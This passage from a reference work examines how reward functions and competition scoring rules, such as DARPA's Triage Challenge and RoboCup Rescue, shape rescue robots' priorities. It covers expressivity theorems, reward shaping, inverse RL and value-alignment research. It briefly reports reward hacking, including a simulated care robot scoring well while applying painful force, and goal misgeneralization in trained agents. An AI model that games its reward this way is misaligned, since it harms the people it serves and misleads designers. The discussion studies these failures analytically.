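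A fisherman who always sails alone, like the shepherd on the hillside, has less reason to accept the policy of saving the larger group. Saunders allows that the fisherman may still gain from it over a lifetime, since he could be in the larger group when a building burns or medicine runs short. The argument for a lottery is therefore strongest when the same people are in the smaller group in every kind of emergency, as the residents of a remote hamlet might be.

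### Goals that no single reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some goals have no matching reward function, if the reward may depend only on the latest step. One of their examples translates easily into a rescue. A robot must search the east of a town on one day and the west on the other, in either order, and its state records only whether it is the first day or the second. Write E₁ for the reward for going east on the first day, W₂ for going west on the second, and so on. The two acceptable plans together earn

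(E₁ + W₂) + (W₁ + E₂)

The two unacceptable plans, east twice and west twice, together earn

(E₁ + E₂) + (W₁ + W₂)

These totals are equal, so the two acceptable plans cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting the second day doesn't help. The problem disappears if the state also records where the robot went on the first day.

Goals that no reward can express are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and nearly every setting they tried produced some sets that no reward could express. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a matching reward or reports that none exists. However, finding a reward for each disaster may not be enough to write a general rule, because a goal can have a matching reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all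 of them.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proves that a step-by-step reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent a ranking of risky histories if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. The theorem has been formalised in the proof checker Lean. Each of the five axioms conflicts with at least one view described earlier in this reference.

| Axiom | What it requires | A view that breaks it |
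|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they tie | Taurek's, if neither rescue is better and yet they are not exactly equal |
| Transitivity | No circular rankings | Treating small differences in lives saved as ties |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option keeps their order | Diamond's preference for the coin |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst options is as good as the middle one | Strict priority for lives over robots |
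| Temporal indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories only scales the difference between them | Searching east and west in either order |

Adding information to the state can fix a violation of the last axiom, but it cannot by itself fix a violation of independence, because a run's history doesn't include the chances each person had. Two runs in which the rescuer reaches South look the same whether or not North had a chance, unless the designer makes the draw an event, as with the extra action above.

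*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for agents with several rewards. A single reward can rank all policies in the same order as a goal that combines those rewards only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. A single reward therefore can't represent maximin over expected returns, which ranks policies by the expected return of the worst-off person, unless the same person is worst off under every policy. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem with Harsanyi's.

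They also prove that, when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, no step-by-step reward can replace the total return of every possible run with its square root or logarithm. A designer who would rather save five people for certain than take an even chance of saving eleven therefore cannot get this caution by adjusting the points per person. In a known environment, the designer could still add a running tally to the state and give its square root as a reward at the end.

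These results are about ranking every policy, which a designer may not need to do. Skalse and Abate show that for any policy that involves no chance and depends only on the present state, some reward makes that policy the best one. A designer can therefore choose a reward that always sends the rescuer to North, but no reward makes the lottery the only best policy. The lottery is a best policy only if both sites earn the same reward, as they do when the designer multiplies the expected benefit at North by a severity weight of 1.2. Every policy is then equally good, including one that always goes to South.

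Several reward functions together can express goals that a single one can't. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites a proof of this by Miura and gives the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a limit. But more expressive ways of specifying goals make learning harder. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify an agent's goal and finds none that is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes more recent work on agents that keep a running total and can pursue goals such as holding a quantity within a range.

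### Learning to give fair chances

The simplest way to run a lottery is to train one policy for each site and pick one at random at the start of each emergency. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier method of this kind, called a stochastic mixture policy. The designer can calculate the odds separately, as in the maximin calculation, and neither policy needs an unusual reward.

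Siddique and colleagues train agents to find the odds themselves. Their method learns a set of policies for different Gini weights, and one version learns policies that choose actions at random. They prove that such policies can be fairer than deterministic ones, and their methods produced fairer results than existing ones in tests across three domains. The methods aim for fairness between objectives, so they apply it to individual victims only if the designer makes each victim an objective.

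*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) starts with agents that have already learned the long-term value of each action. It uses those values to estimate how much each possible allocation would improve fairness, then adjusts the allocation without further training. This changes who gets a resource, but the method does not rely on a lottery.

*Computable Fairness* (2026) works directly with allocation probabilities. It gives recipients who contribute more a higher probability, and a parameter β controls how strongly the probabilities favour them. An operator sets the balance between efficiency and an even spread, and the method finds the β that suits it. If expected lives saved took the place of contribution, the probability of going to South would be

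1 / (1 + exp(−0.1β))

At β = 0 this is a coin toss, and at β = 10 the rescuer goes to South 73% of the time. No non-negative β gives North more than an even chance, although ex ante maximin would send the rescuer there seven times in eight. The formula spreads chances more evenly between the sites, but does not account for how badly off the people at each site would be without help.

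## Scoring rules for rescue robots and what they reward

Organisers of robot competitions also write formulas that score rescues. Engineers rather than learning algorithms try to raise these scores, but a formula that gives more points for one casualty than another influences their robots much as a reward function would. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) contain an unusually detailed example. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, issued the final version on 24 August 2026 for the last event of its Triage Challenge, a three-year contest for robots and drones that find and assess casualties.

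Actors and manikins with simulated injuries play the casualties. The robots may not touch them, and a collision with a casualty ends the run immediately, a far stricter rule than the 1-point penalty in PA-SaR's reward. Software must find, assess and sort the casualties without human help, although people may steer the robots part of the time. Teams first compete on four test courses, called gates, each scored from 0 to 100. The best four teams then work alongside human medics.

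### Points for finding casualties early

Gate 1 tests how quickly robots find casualties in 15 minutes. Apart from rounding, and a rule that turns negative scores into 0, the score is

100 × [(L₁ − 0.5K₁) + (L₂ − 0.5K₂) + … + (L_T − 0.5K_T)] / (C × T)

The scoring computer takes a count every five seconds, so there are T = 180 counts. Lᵢ is the number of casualties the team has found by count i, Kᵢ is the number of false reports so far, and C is the total number of casualties.

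Once the team finds a casualty, that person adds to every later count. If there are 20 casualties, finding one at the start adds 5 points, finding one halfway through adds 2.5, and finding one in the last seconds adds almost nothing. Without false reports, the score depends only on the average time casualties wait, counting 15 minutes for anyone the team never finds. Gate 1 therefore works like a penalty at each step for every person still waiting.

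Each minute a casualty waits lowers the score by the same amount, whether the injury is a sprained wrist or a severed artery. In the two-site example, suppose the sites lie in opposite directions and the robot has time for both. If it goes to North first, it finds one person after 5 steps and the other two after 20, for a total wait of 45 steps. If it goes to South first, it finds two people after 10 steps and the third after 25, which also totals 45. Gate 1 would rank the two routes equally, although the person at North is in far more danger.

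A false report loses half of what a correct one would earn at the same moment. A robot therefore gains points on average by reporting a possible casualty if the probability that it is right is above one third. Looking again first may earn more. With a probability of 0.5 and ten minutes remaining, a second look that settled the question would be worth taking if it took less than five minutes and the robot had nothing else to do. DARPA also caps the number of reports, at a level it keeps secret, to discourage guessing.

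### The bleeding, the walking and the dead

In Gate 2, teams receive the casualties' locations in advance and have five minutes to put each person in one of five classes:

| Class | Definition |
|---|---|
| Urgent, bleeding | Probably needs help within 5 minutes |
| Urgent, airway | Probably needs help within 10 minutes |
| Non-urgent, can walk | Should survive at least 25 minutes without help |
| Non-urgent, cannot walk | Should survive at least 25 minutes without help |
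| Deceased | No signs of life |

The formula is the same as in Gate 1, except that correct classifications replace casualties found and wrong classifications replace false reports. All five classes count equally, so a robot earns as much for recognising a dead person as for recognising someone who is bleeding to death. If five of 20 casualties were urgent, a team that instantly and correctly classified only the other 15 would score 75, while a team that did so for only the five urgent ones would score 25.

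DARPA describes this gate as a test of whether teams can identify severely injured people within minutes, but a team can earn most of its points without finding anyone who needs urgent care. Recognising the other casualties does help, because a medic who knows that someone is walking around or already dead can go elsewhere. That information is most useful when it directs medics to an urgent case.

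The rules also penalise missing an emergency and raising a false alarm equally. Any wrong class loses half a casualty's worth of points, and teams cannot correct a report. If a robot reports that a bleeding person is dead, medics may walk past someone with five minutes to live, whereas reporting that a dead person is bleeding wastes a medic's trip. Hospital triage programs usually penalise missed emergencies more than false alarms.

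When all errors carry the same penalty, a robot maximizes its expected score by reporting the most likely class, as long as that class's probability is above one third. Suppose a robot estimates a 25% chance that a woman lying on the ground has urgent bleeding, a 30% chance that she has an urgent airway injury and a 45% chance that she is non-urgent. Reporting "non-urgent" has the highest expected score, although there is a 55% chance that she needs help within ten minutes. Splitting urgent casualties into two classes makes this problem worse, because reporting one urgent class is penalized if the casualty belongs to the other. If calling her urgent for the wrong reason still earned most of the points, the robot would score higher by reporting her as urgent.

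DARPA's definition of death is broader than START's test for a black tag, because a robot that may not touch anyone cannot open an airway first. DARPA counts an unresponsive person whose chest does not rise as deceased, even if tilting the head back would have restored breathing.

*DARPA Triage Challenge*, a set of slides by program manager Jeremy Pamplin, reports results from a separate contest with a different measure. In it, programs use patient data to predict who will need life-saving treatment, and they are scored on balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of patients needing a treatment whom the program identifies and the share of the others whom it correctly rules out. If 10 of 100 patients need the treatment, missing one of them lowers balanced accuracy nine times as much as one false alarm. In 2025, four of nine teams exceeded 60% at predicting from vital signs alone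 who would need bleeding controlled, and none exceeded 80%.

### Who gets the first seats out

Gate 3 averages accuracy scores for injuries, alertness and evacuation priority, and gives no credit for speed. Gate 4 scores heart and breathing rates in the same way, with equal credit for every casualty.

Evacuation priority depends on how alert people are. Those who are alive but unresponsive go first, followed by those with abnormal alertness, then alert people who cannot walk. The walking wounded and the dead share the lowest level. Someone who is bleeding heavily and cannot walk but still speaks clearly is therefore urgent in Gate 2 but only third in Gate 3. This makes some sense, because medics can often stop bleeding on the spot, while an unconscious person needs a hospital.

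There is no category like START's "expectant" for people whom treatment cannot save. An unresponsive casualty who is still breathing gets first priority for a seat, even if their injuries are certain to be fatal. Like severity weights that only rise, this can take a seat from someone who would have survived with it.

Failing to report a casualty's evacuation priority counts against the team as much as reporting the wrong one. A robot should therefore always guess in this part of Gate 3, whereas in Gate 2 it should report nothing if no class has a probability above one third.

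### The score for working with medics

After the gates, robots and medics work together on the course. Each casualty with a life-threatening injury has a set time after which nobody can save them. If a medic arrives in time to treat the injury, the casualty counts as treated. Apart from rounding, the team's score is 100 times a weighted sum of five parts, plus 15 points if the robots operate without human control for at least 60% of the run.

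The table gives each part's weight and the most it can add for one casualty. It assumes 50 casualties, ten of whom will die during the run if untreated, and eight seats on the first evacuation vehicles.

| Part of the score | Weight | Most points for one casualty |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent casualties treated in time | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Finding casualties quickly | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Classifying them quickly and correctly | 0.25 | 0.5 |
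| Correct evacuation priorities | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Choosing people for the first vehicles | 0.15 | 1.9 |

This score, unlike the gates, gives urgent casualties extra weight. A non-urgent casualty can add at most 1.3 points, for being found, classified and given the right priority. An urgent one can add 3.3 if a medic also treats them, or about 5.2 if they remain unresponsive and get a seat.

The competition's treatment score counts only people with life-threatening injuries. If the person at North has such an injury and the two people at South do not, only a medic who goes to North raises the score, and adding more people with less serious injuries at South would not change that. In the two-site example, help at South saves more lives on average because less serious injuries can still kill, but the treatment score does not count deaths from those injuries.

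The speed scores follow a different timeline from the simulated injuries. The score for finding casualties falls over 25 minutes, starting at once, even though medics may enter only after ten minutes and no casualty's condition changes before then. Finding someone in the first minute instead of the ninth can add as much as 0.16 points, although medics can't reach them any sooner. Finding casualties early does give the team more time to plan where to send the medics.

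### What the autonomy bonus is worth

With ten urgent casualties, treating one more adds 2 points to the first part of the score, so the 15-point autonomy bonus is worth as much as treating 7.5 more. Finding every casualty two minutes earlier is worth as much as treating one more, since it adds 8 points to the location score, which has a weight of a quarter.

The comparison with 7.5 casualties understates how much patients count. Other parts of the score also reward things that help them, and robots that find people faster should help medics treat more people. If we count all the points in the table that an urgent casualty can add, the bonus is worth about 4.5 casualties who are treated but don't get a seat, or about three who also get one.

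The bonus also seldom forces teams to choose between keeping their robots autonomous and helping a patient. Teams reach this stage only after showing that their robots can operate on their own for at least 60% of each run through the first three gates. In a 25-minute run, a team can control its robots for up to ten minutes and still keep the bonus.

Suppose a team has used up those ten minutes and its robot gets stuck near someone who is bleeding. An operator could drive it free in time for it to guide a medic there, but taking the controls would lose 15 points and gain about 5 at most. A team that cared only about its score would leave the robot where it was. Autonomy can save lives later by letting a few responders run many robots, but the bonus is the same size however many people are dying on the course.

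DARPA's tie-break rule reflects another priority. If two teams have the same total, the one with more points for location, classification and evacuation priority ranks higher, and treatment is not a tie-breaker. Suppose one team's medics treat nine of ten urgent casualties and another's treat six, which puts the second team 6 points behind. If its location and classification scores are both 12 points higher and everything else is equal, the second team draws level and wins the tie-break, although its medics treated three fewer people.

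### The organisers' case

DARPA designed the contest to improve technology for detecting signs of injury, which the rules call its priority. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* says the final stage aims to find out how robots can help medics carry out more accurate and timely triage. The medics decide whom to treat. On this view, the score should mostly measure the information robots supply, because the number of people treated also depends on the medics' skill and which direction they happen to go.

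This is a good argument for equal weights in a test of sensors. An engineer who wants to know whether a camera can tell a living person from a dead one needs to test it on both, and has no reason to count one more than the other. Limiting the effect of the medics' skill also makes sense when a single run decides a $1.5 million prize.

Medics' decisions still depend partly on the robots, though. Each team's software must show medics where casualties are, whether they are urgent, and whether they have severe bleeding or trouble breathing. A medic with 50 names on a phone will probably go to those marked urgent, so someone a robot wrongly marks as non-urgent may wait too long. The software itself submits the list of people to evacuate in the first vehicles, although teams may let it use updates from the medics.

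Pamplin sums up the technology's benefits as "Time Saved = Lives Saved". In DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*, he adds that current triage methods are slow and fragile. The slogan is true when faster information brings help to people whose condition is getting worse, but not for every minute that Gate 1 rewards. Finding someone with a sprained ankle five minutes sooner saves no life unless it frees a medic for someone else.

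### The November 2026 final

The University of Maryland's team, RoboScout, won the final and the $1.5 million prize. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the scenario as a tornado that had just struck an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped in cars, and others lay on the ground or walked around asking for help. RoboScout used custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots made by Boston Dynamics.

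DART, a team from the research organisation Battelle, came second and received $500,000. It had won the gates for finding casualties, rapid triage and trauma assessment, while RoboScout had won only the gate for vital signs. DART's better results on the separate tasks therefore did not bring it first place when robots and medics worked together. Each team had only one championship run, which is too little evidence to say why, and luck may have decided the result.

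DARPA describes the top prize as an award for "most lives saved", but under the rules it went to the team with the highest total score. Timely treatment made up only a fifth of that score before the bonus. RoboScout may well have saved the most simulated lives, but winning the prize does not prove it, and DARPA's list of winners gives neither the scores nor the number of people treated.

At an earlier event, in 2025, RoboScout received a "No One Left Behind" award for finding the most casualties but finished second overall, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again*. DART won with 728 points to RoboScout's 630, under rules that gave points for assessing injuries as well as finding people.

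### Lives and buildings in RoboCup Rescue

RoboCup Rescue is an international competition that includes a league for simulated disasters. Programs control ambulance crews, fire brigades and police in a city after an earthquake, and they decide for themselves whom to dig out first. The league's traditional scoring formula is

(P + H / H₀) × √(B / B₀)

Here P is the number of people alive at the end. H is their total remaining health, and H₀ is the total health at the start. B is the area of undamaged buildings, and B₀ is the total area of buildings.

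The formula gives no points for finding or classifying people, so a program that locates everyone but rescues nobody gains nothing from its search. Health counts far less than survival because H / H₀ cannot exceed 1. Even restoring every survivor from near death to full health adds less to the score than one extra survivor would. That may be acceptable for a broken arm, but the formula also gives very little weight to the difference between a full recovery and permanent, severe injury.

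Protecting buildings can raise the score a great deal. Suppose 80 people survive with half of the original total health, and 64% of the building area is undamaged. The score is 80.5 × 0.8 = 64.4. If the fire brigades had kept 81% undamaged, it would have been 80.5 × 0.9 = 72.5. The program would need about ten more survivors to gain as much by saving lives. If only eight people had survived, the same improvement in building area would add about as much as one more survivor. The number of additional survivors needed to match a given reduction in building damage therefore depends on how many people are alive.

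The disaster reward of Rigley and colleagues had the same problem, because it multiplied deaths by costs. Multiplication in RoboCup's formula also means that a program scores zero if every building is damaged, even if it has evacuated everyone safely. P already counts the people whom fire kills during the simulation, so a utilitarian would add only the further harm from fire, such as homelessness, and would still count the survivors if every building burned.

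A DARPA team can therefore gain points for information that helps nobody, while a RoboCup program can gain points by protecting buildings instead of saving people. RoboCup's formula is closer to a reward for lives saved when the program's choices have little effect on damage to buildings.

### Robots at real disasters

Responders have used robots at real disasters since at least 2001, when they drove small tracked machines into the rubble of the World Trade Center to search for victims. People steered those robots and decided where to send them. Much recent equipment is also meant to let responders see into places that are dangerous to enter.

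In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security brought responders to El Paso, Texas, to assess a four-legged robot with cameras and an arm. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) describes how responders can steer it remotely into an area to observe conditions and collect information from a safe distance. EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, reports similar tests in which responders operated ground robots around a rubble pile simulating a collapsed building. In these tests, the robots helped people see more, but people still decided whom to help.

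Some software for responders ranks buildings. CLARKE, a system from Texas A&M University, grades the damage to each structure in an affected area and colours it accordingly on a map. *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (Texas A&M University, 2026) reports that users from 63 agencies in 14 US states and Puerto Rico have trained on it. A crew that followed the colours from worst to best would reach a flattened, empty warehouse before a cracked block of flats full of people, so someone still has to add information the map leaves out, such as whether a building is occupied.

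The teams in DARPA's contest have gone further towards ranking people. The University of Pennsylvania's *Autonomous Search-and-Triage Robots for the DARPA Triage Challenge* describes drones and ground robots that locate victims, assess their injuries and prioritise medical help. A Carnegie Mellon team built an AI that runs flying and walking robots. It helps guide medics to the patients who need help first, according to PSC, a supercomputing centre in Pittsburgh.

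Priorities can be set in this way without a learned policy. A program can learn to recognise bleeding or abnormal breathing from sensor data, while a rule written by people determines which signs make a patient urgent. DARPA's classes work like this. The moral choice is then in the written rule, which a doctor can read and dispute, though recognition errors still affect who gets help.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can instead learn the order of visits from its reward, as the supply drones of Calyam and colleagues did in simulation. Liu and colleagues' hospital agent and Jensen and colleagues' drone did not deal with real patients either, and neither the remote-controlled robots nor the building maps set priorities among victims of a real disaster. Before using such a policy, a service would need to compare its choices with those of experienced responders, including cases where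 the responders would not treat the patient with the most points first.

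## Reading a moral theory off a reward function, and testing for it

A reward function that gives extra weight to badly injured people ranks rescues much as a prioritarian would, but this doesn't show that an agent trained on it has prioritarian priorities or that its designer is a prioritarian. Other reward functions can lead to the same choices, philosophers can restate very different moral theories as instructions to maximise something, and a trained agent may not do what its reward function favours.

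### Different rewards with the same result

An agent that earns points only when it reaches a victim may wander for thousands of steps before it earns any. Designers therefore often add small rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Some shaping changes an agent's priorities, but one kind provably does not. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives every state a number, and changes the reward r for a step from state s to state s′ to

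r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the discounted total for a run, the potentials of all later states cancel, leaving only that of the starting state. The total for every run from that state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of the runs stays the same. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that in tasks without an end, this shaping preserves the ranking of all probability distributions over runs with the same starting conditions. To preserve the ranking in a rescue that ends, the designer must also set the potential of every final state to zero.

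Suppose the rescuer in the two-site example earns 1 point per person reached, with γ = 1. The designer adds a potential that rises by 1 with each of the first four steps towards North and returns to 0 on arrival. The rescuer now earns 1 point for each of those four steps and 1 − 4 = −3 for the fifth, when it arrives. North is still worth 1 in total, and South is still worth 2. Someone who saw only the points for the early steps would think the designer cared most about North. If the designer forgot to subtract the four points on arrival, North would be worth 5 and the rescuer would go there.

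Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. A rescuer who goes to North might have a severity weight of 3 or 300 for the person there, or no severity weight and a discount factor of 0.85.

These explanations make different predictions about other cases. If North were 10 steps away, as far as South, a rescuer with the severity weight would still go to North, but one with the discount factor would go to South. Observing more choices therefore rules out some reward functions, but it can't determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling all of them leaves every choice the same.

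### Moral theories restated as something to maximise

Consequentialising a moral theory that seems to be about duties or rights means restating it as an instruction to bring about the best outcome. The usual method is to count the act itself as part of the outcome. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore, among others, have argued that any plausible moral theory can be consequentialised.

For example, to forbid the robot on Dargasz's bridge from pushing people into the river, a consequentialiser ranks every outcome in which the robot has pushed someone below every outcome in which it has not. If pushing one person would stop two other robots from pushing one person each, someone who believes in the prohibition would still refuse to push, so the ranking must treat this robot's pushes as worse than those of other robots. A designer can easily do this, because each robot has its own reward function.

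Campbell Brown, in *Consequentialize This* (2011), argues that some theories cannot be treated this way. On his definition, a consequentialist theory must, among other things, rank outcomes the same way for every agent. A ranking that gives special importance to one's own pushes fails this condition.

An agent's maximising a number is no evidence that its priorities are utilitarian. Rigley and colleagues remark that all their drones could be viewed, at a high level of abstraction, as maximising utility, although the drones were meant to follow quite different ethical principles. Evidence that a reward function encodes a particular theory has to come from which outcomes it scores higher. Even a reward function that matched a theory's rankings perfectly would leave out the theory's reasons. A person who believes in rights and a robot that loses 1,000 points for pushing someone might both avoid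 pushing anyone, but only the person could explain why pushing is wrong.

### Agents that depart from their reward

A reward function determines which policy is best, but training may produce a different one. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner of a grid and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200 per run, on which it isn't hungry.

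Over 5,000 training runs, the same reward function led to an average total of 232,055 with one learning algorithm and 107 with another. Changing the discount factor (γ) had similar effects. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by the agents' true scores at γ = 0.99 and again at γ = 0.8, and found almost no correlation between the two rankings. Predicting an agent's behaviour from its reward function therefore also requires knowing how the agent learned.

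An agent can also learn to pursue something that merely coincided with reward during training. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end. A rescue agent trained on maps where the worst injured always lay near the epicentre might learn to head for the epicentre. It would then pass badly injured people elsewhere, even though its reward function included a weight for severity.

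### Engineering settings or moral claims

A programmer might object that this reads too much into the numbers, because most reward values are settings that help an agent learn, and designers never meant them as moral claims. The evidence supports this description of designers. Booth and colleagues found that 97% of 30 experts shaped their rewards even though every available algorithm could learn without shaping. One expert explained a value by saying, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

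*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes for particular training situations as evidence of what the designer wants. The agent infers which goals could have led the designer to write that reward, and acts cautiously in new situations. For example, if a designer had tested a rescue reward only on maps with adult victims, the agent could treat the priority of children as unknown.

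The objection is right that one can't infer a programmer's moral beliefs from a severity weight. But if raising the weight from 1 to 3 sends the only rescuer to one person instead of two, the weight determines who gets help, whatever the programmer intended. The two people left behind can reasonably ask for a justification, which successful training doesn't provide.

A designer can check whether a setting is purely technical by changing it and seeing whether anyone's priority changes. Adding potential-based shaping doesn't change priorities as long as the agent learns the best policy, but changing the discount factor may change them when people compete for help.

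### How designers choose the numbers

For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed rewards for self-driving cars. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. Only one of the ten papers the study focused on fully specified its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. Without these details, a reader cannot work out how an agent trades time against other goals.

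In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. The researchers also gave 30 experts an hour each to train an agent for the Hungry Thirsty task. The experts tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 53% submitted one that failed to encode the task. Most of the submitted rewards worked when food and water were close together, but fewer than half worked when food and water were at opposite corners. Of 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over another that performed much better with at least one standard algorithm.

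The main mistake was to score each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how the points would add up over time. One expert gave 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under this reward was to stay at the water and drink forever. A rescue designer would make the same mistake by giving 1 point for each step beside a stable patient and 20 points for saving a critical one, because an agent could earn more by staying with the stable patient for 21 steps.

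To give designers better feedback, Muslimani and colleagues (2025) proposed a score that compares a reward function's ranking of runs with an expert's. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs of runs that the two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Agreement on 12 of 15 pairs gives (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. A designer can compute this score without training an agent.

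*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the score with 11 practitioners, who set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained with the resulting rewards landed on target 63% of the time if the practitioners had seen the score and 20% if they had not. With only six people in one group and five in the other, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Setting the weights was still slow, since people changed them 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it.

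Language models can now do much of this work by writing a reward, training an agent and revising the reward after seeing the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods. It also tests 30 ways of improving them, but only four clearly helped. Some agents scored well by doing harm. A simulated care robot earned a high score for scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Automation speeds up the search for a reward that scores well, but somebody still has to decide what the score should measure.

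### Learning priorities from clinicians or the public

Designers can also learn a reward from other people's choices. In the standard method, which Muslimani and colleagues (2026) describe, people watch pairs of runs and say which they prefer. The program assumes that the probability of preferring run 1 to run 2 is

exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two runs. It then finds the reward function that best fits the answers. If the totals differ by 1, people should prefer the higher-scoring run 73% of the time.

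If 73% of paramedics' answers favour North in the two-site example, the program will give North 1 point more than South. It will do so whether every paramedic is a little unsure, or 73% are certain about North and the rest are certain about South. In both cases the trained agent always goes to North. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism, that single-number rewards can capture people's preferences only on average.

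Voting is one alternative. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) used 1.3 million website visitors' answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. Rigley and colleagues cite this work as an example of learning from lay people. The system learns a model of each voter's preferences, then combines the predicted votes when a new dilemma arises. This makes explicit how views are combined, although a majority can still favour people like themselves.

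A learned reward may also fail after it has passed its tests. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a reward model can make few errors on its data and still lead to a policy far worse than the best one. This happens mainly because the trained agent visits situations that were rare in the data. A model trained on paramedics' choices at road accidents might predict new choices at road accidents well, but assign the wrong rewards after an earthquake, when most of the victims are out of sight.

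### Steering a program to one medic's priorities

In the Moment, a DARPA research programme, aims to match an AI's decisions to those of a particular person instead of an average. DARPA (2022) planned to begin with triage by small military units and then move to mass-casualty events. The programme concerns choices where experienced medics disagree and no answer is clearly correct.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of triage questions for this purpose and labelled the answers by the priorities they reflect. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) used the questions to test whether language models could adopt high or low levels of six attributes, including fairness, utilitarianism and moral desert. In one case, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without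 further instructions, a model chose to treat the thief first, but when asked to give weight to moral desert, it chose the other person.

Four models matched the target on about 50% of questions without instructions and on 66% to 75% with them. The 50% is probably an artefact, because a model that gives the same answer whether the target is high or low will match one of the two. Kaleido, a separate model designed to represent diverse human values, reached 82.6% overall but only 50% on fairness.

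Adams and colleagues use a language model to score each option on each attribute from 0 to 1, and a fixed rule to pick the option whose scores are closest to the target profile. Because scoring and choosing are separate, anyone can inspect the scores or change the profile. But the rule doesn't maximise any attribute. If a medic's profile sets fairness at 0.5 and the options score 0.9 and 0.2, the rule picks the less fair option, because 0.2 is closer to 0.5.

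In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured how much weight 64 military medical staff gave to a patient's moral responsibility, whether the patient belonged to their unit, personal safety, and searching for more casualties. Participants then saw decisions by several AI systems without having to adopt them. When they had to delegate to a system, they chose one matched to human priorities over an unmatched one 85% of the time. They also gave closer matches higher trust ratings, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so the match explained about 5% of the variation in trust.

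British researchers used the programme's methods in trials in October 2025. Medics reviewed the decisions of another "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* from Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory. The priorities tested included patients' future quality and length of life. The programme itself turned to cybersecurity in a phase that began in April 2025, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* from Kitware, a software company that develops the programme's AI. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) gives the new goal as raising the share of decisions people delegate from 60% to 85%.

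Trust in an AI is a poor test of whether its priorities are right. A medic who favours soldiers from their own unit may well trust an AI that does the same, although the World Medical Association tells doctors to consider only medical status. The casualties also have no say in which medic's priorities the AI copies. Designers can consider more people from the start. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* reports that the design process in a British triage drone project took account of casualties and civilians as well as medics and commanders.

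### Dividing confidence between theories

A designer who can't decide between moral theories can give each a share of confidence and train an agent on the combination. The simplest way is to multiply each theory's score by the designer's confidence in it and add the results.

Suppose a designer has 60% confidence in maximising expected survivors and 40% in the ex ante prioritarian formula that takes square roots of survival chances. South is better by 0.1 on the first theory, and North is better by about 0.041 on the second. Weighted by confidence, South's advantage is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and North's is 0.4 × 0.041 ≈ 0.017, so the agent goes to South. The agent would go to North only if the designer's confidence in prioritarianism were above about 71%.

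The result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying all the prioritarian scores by 10 would not change which options that theory prefers, but it would raise North's weighted advantage to 0.17 and send the rescuer there. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* addresses this lack of a common scale between theories with two training methods. One gives each theory votes in proportion to the designer's confidence in it, and the other rescales the theories' scores by how much they vary.

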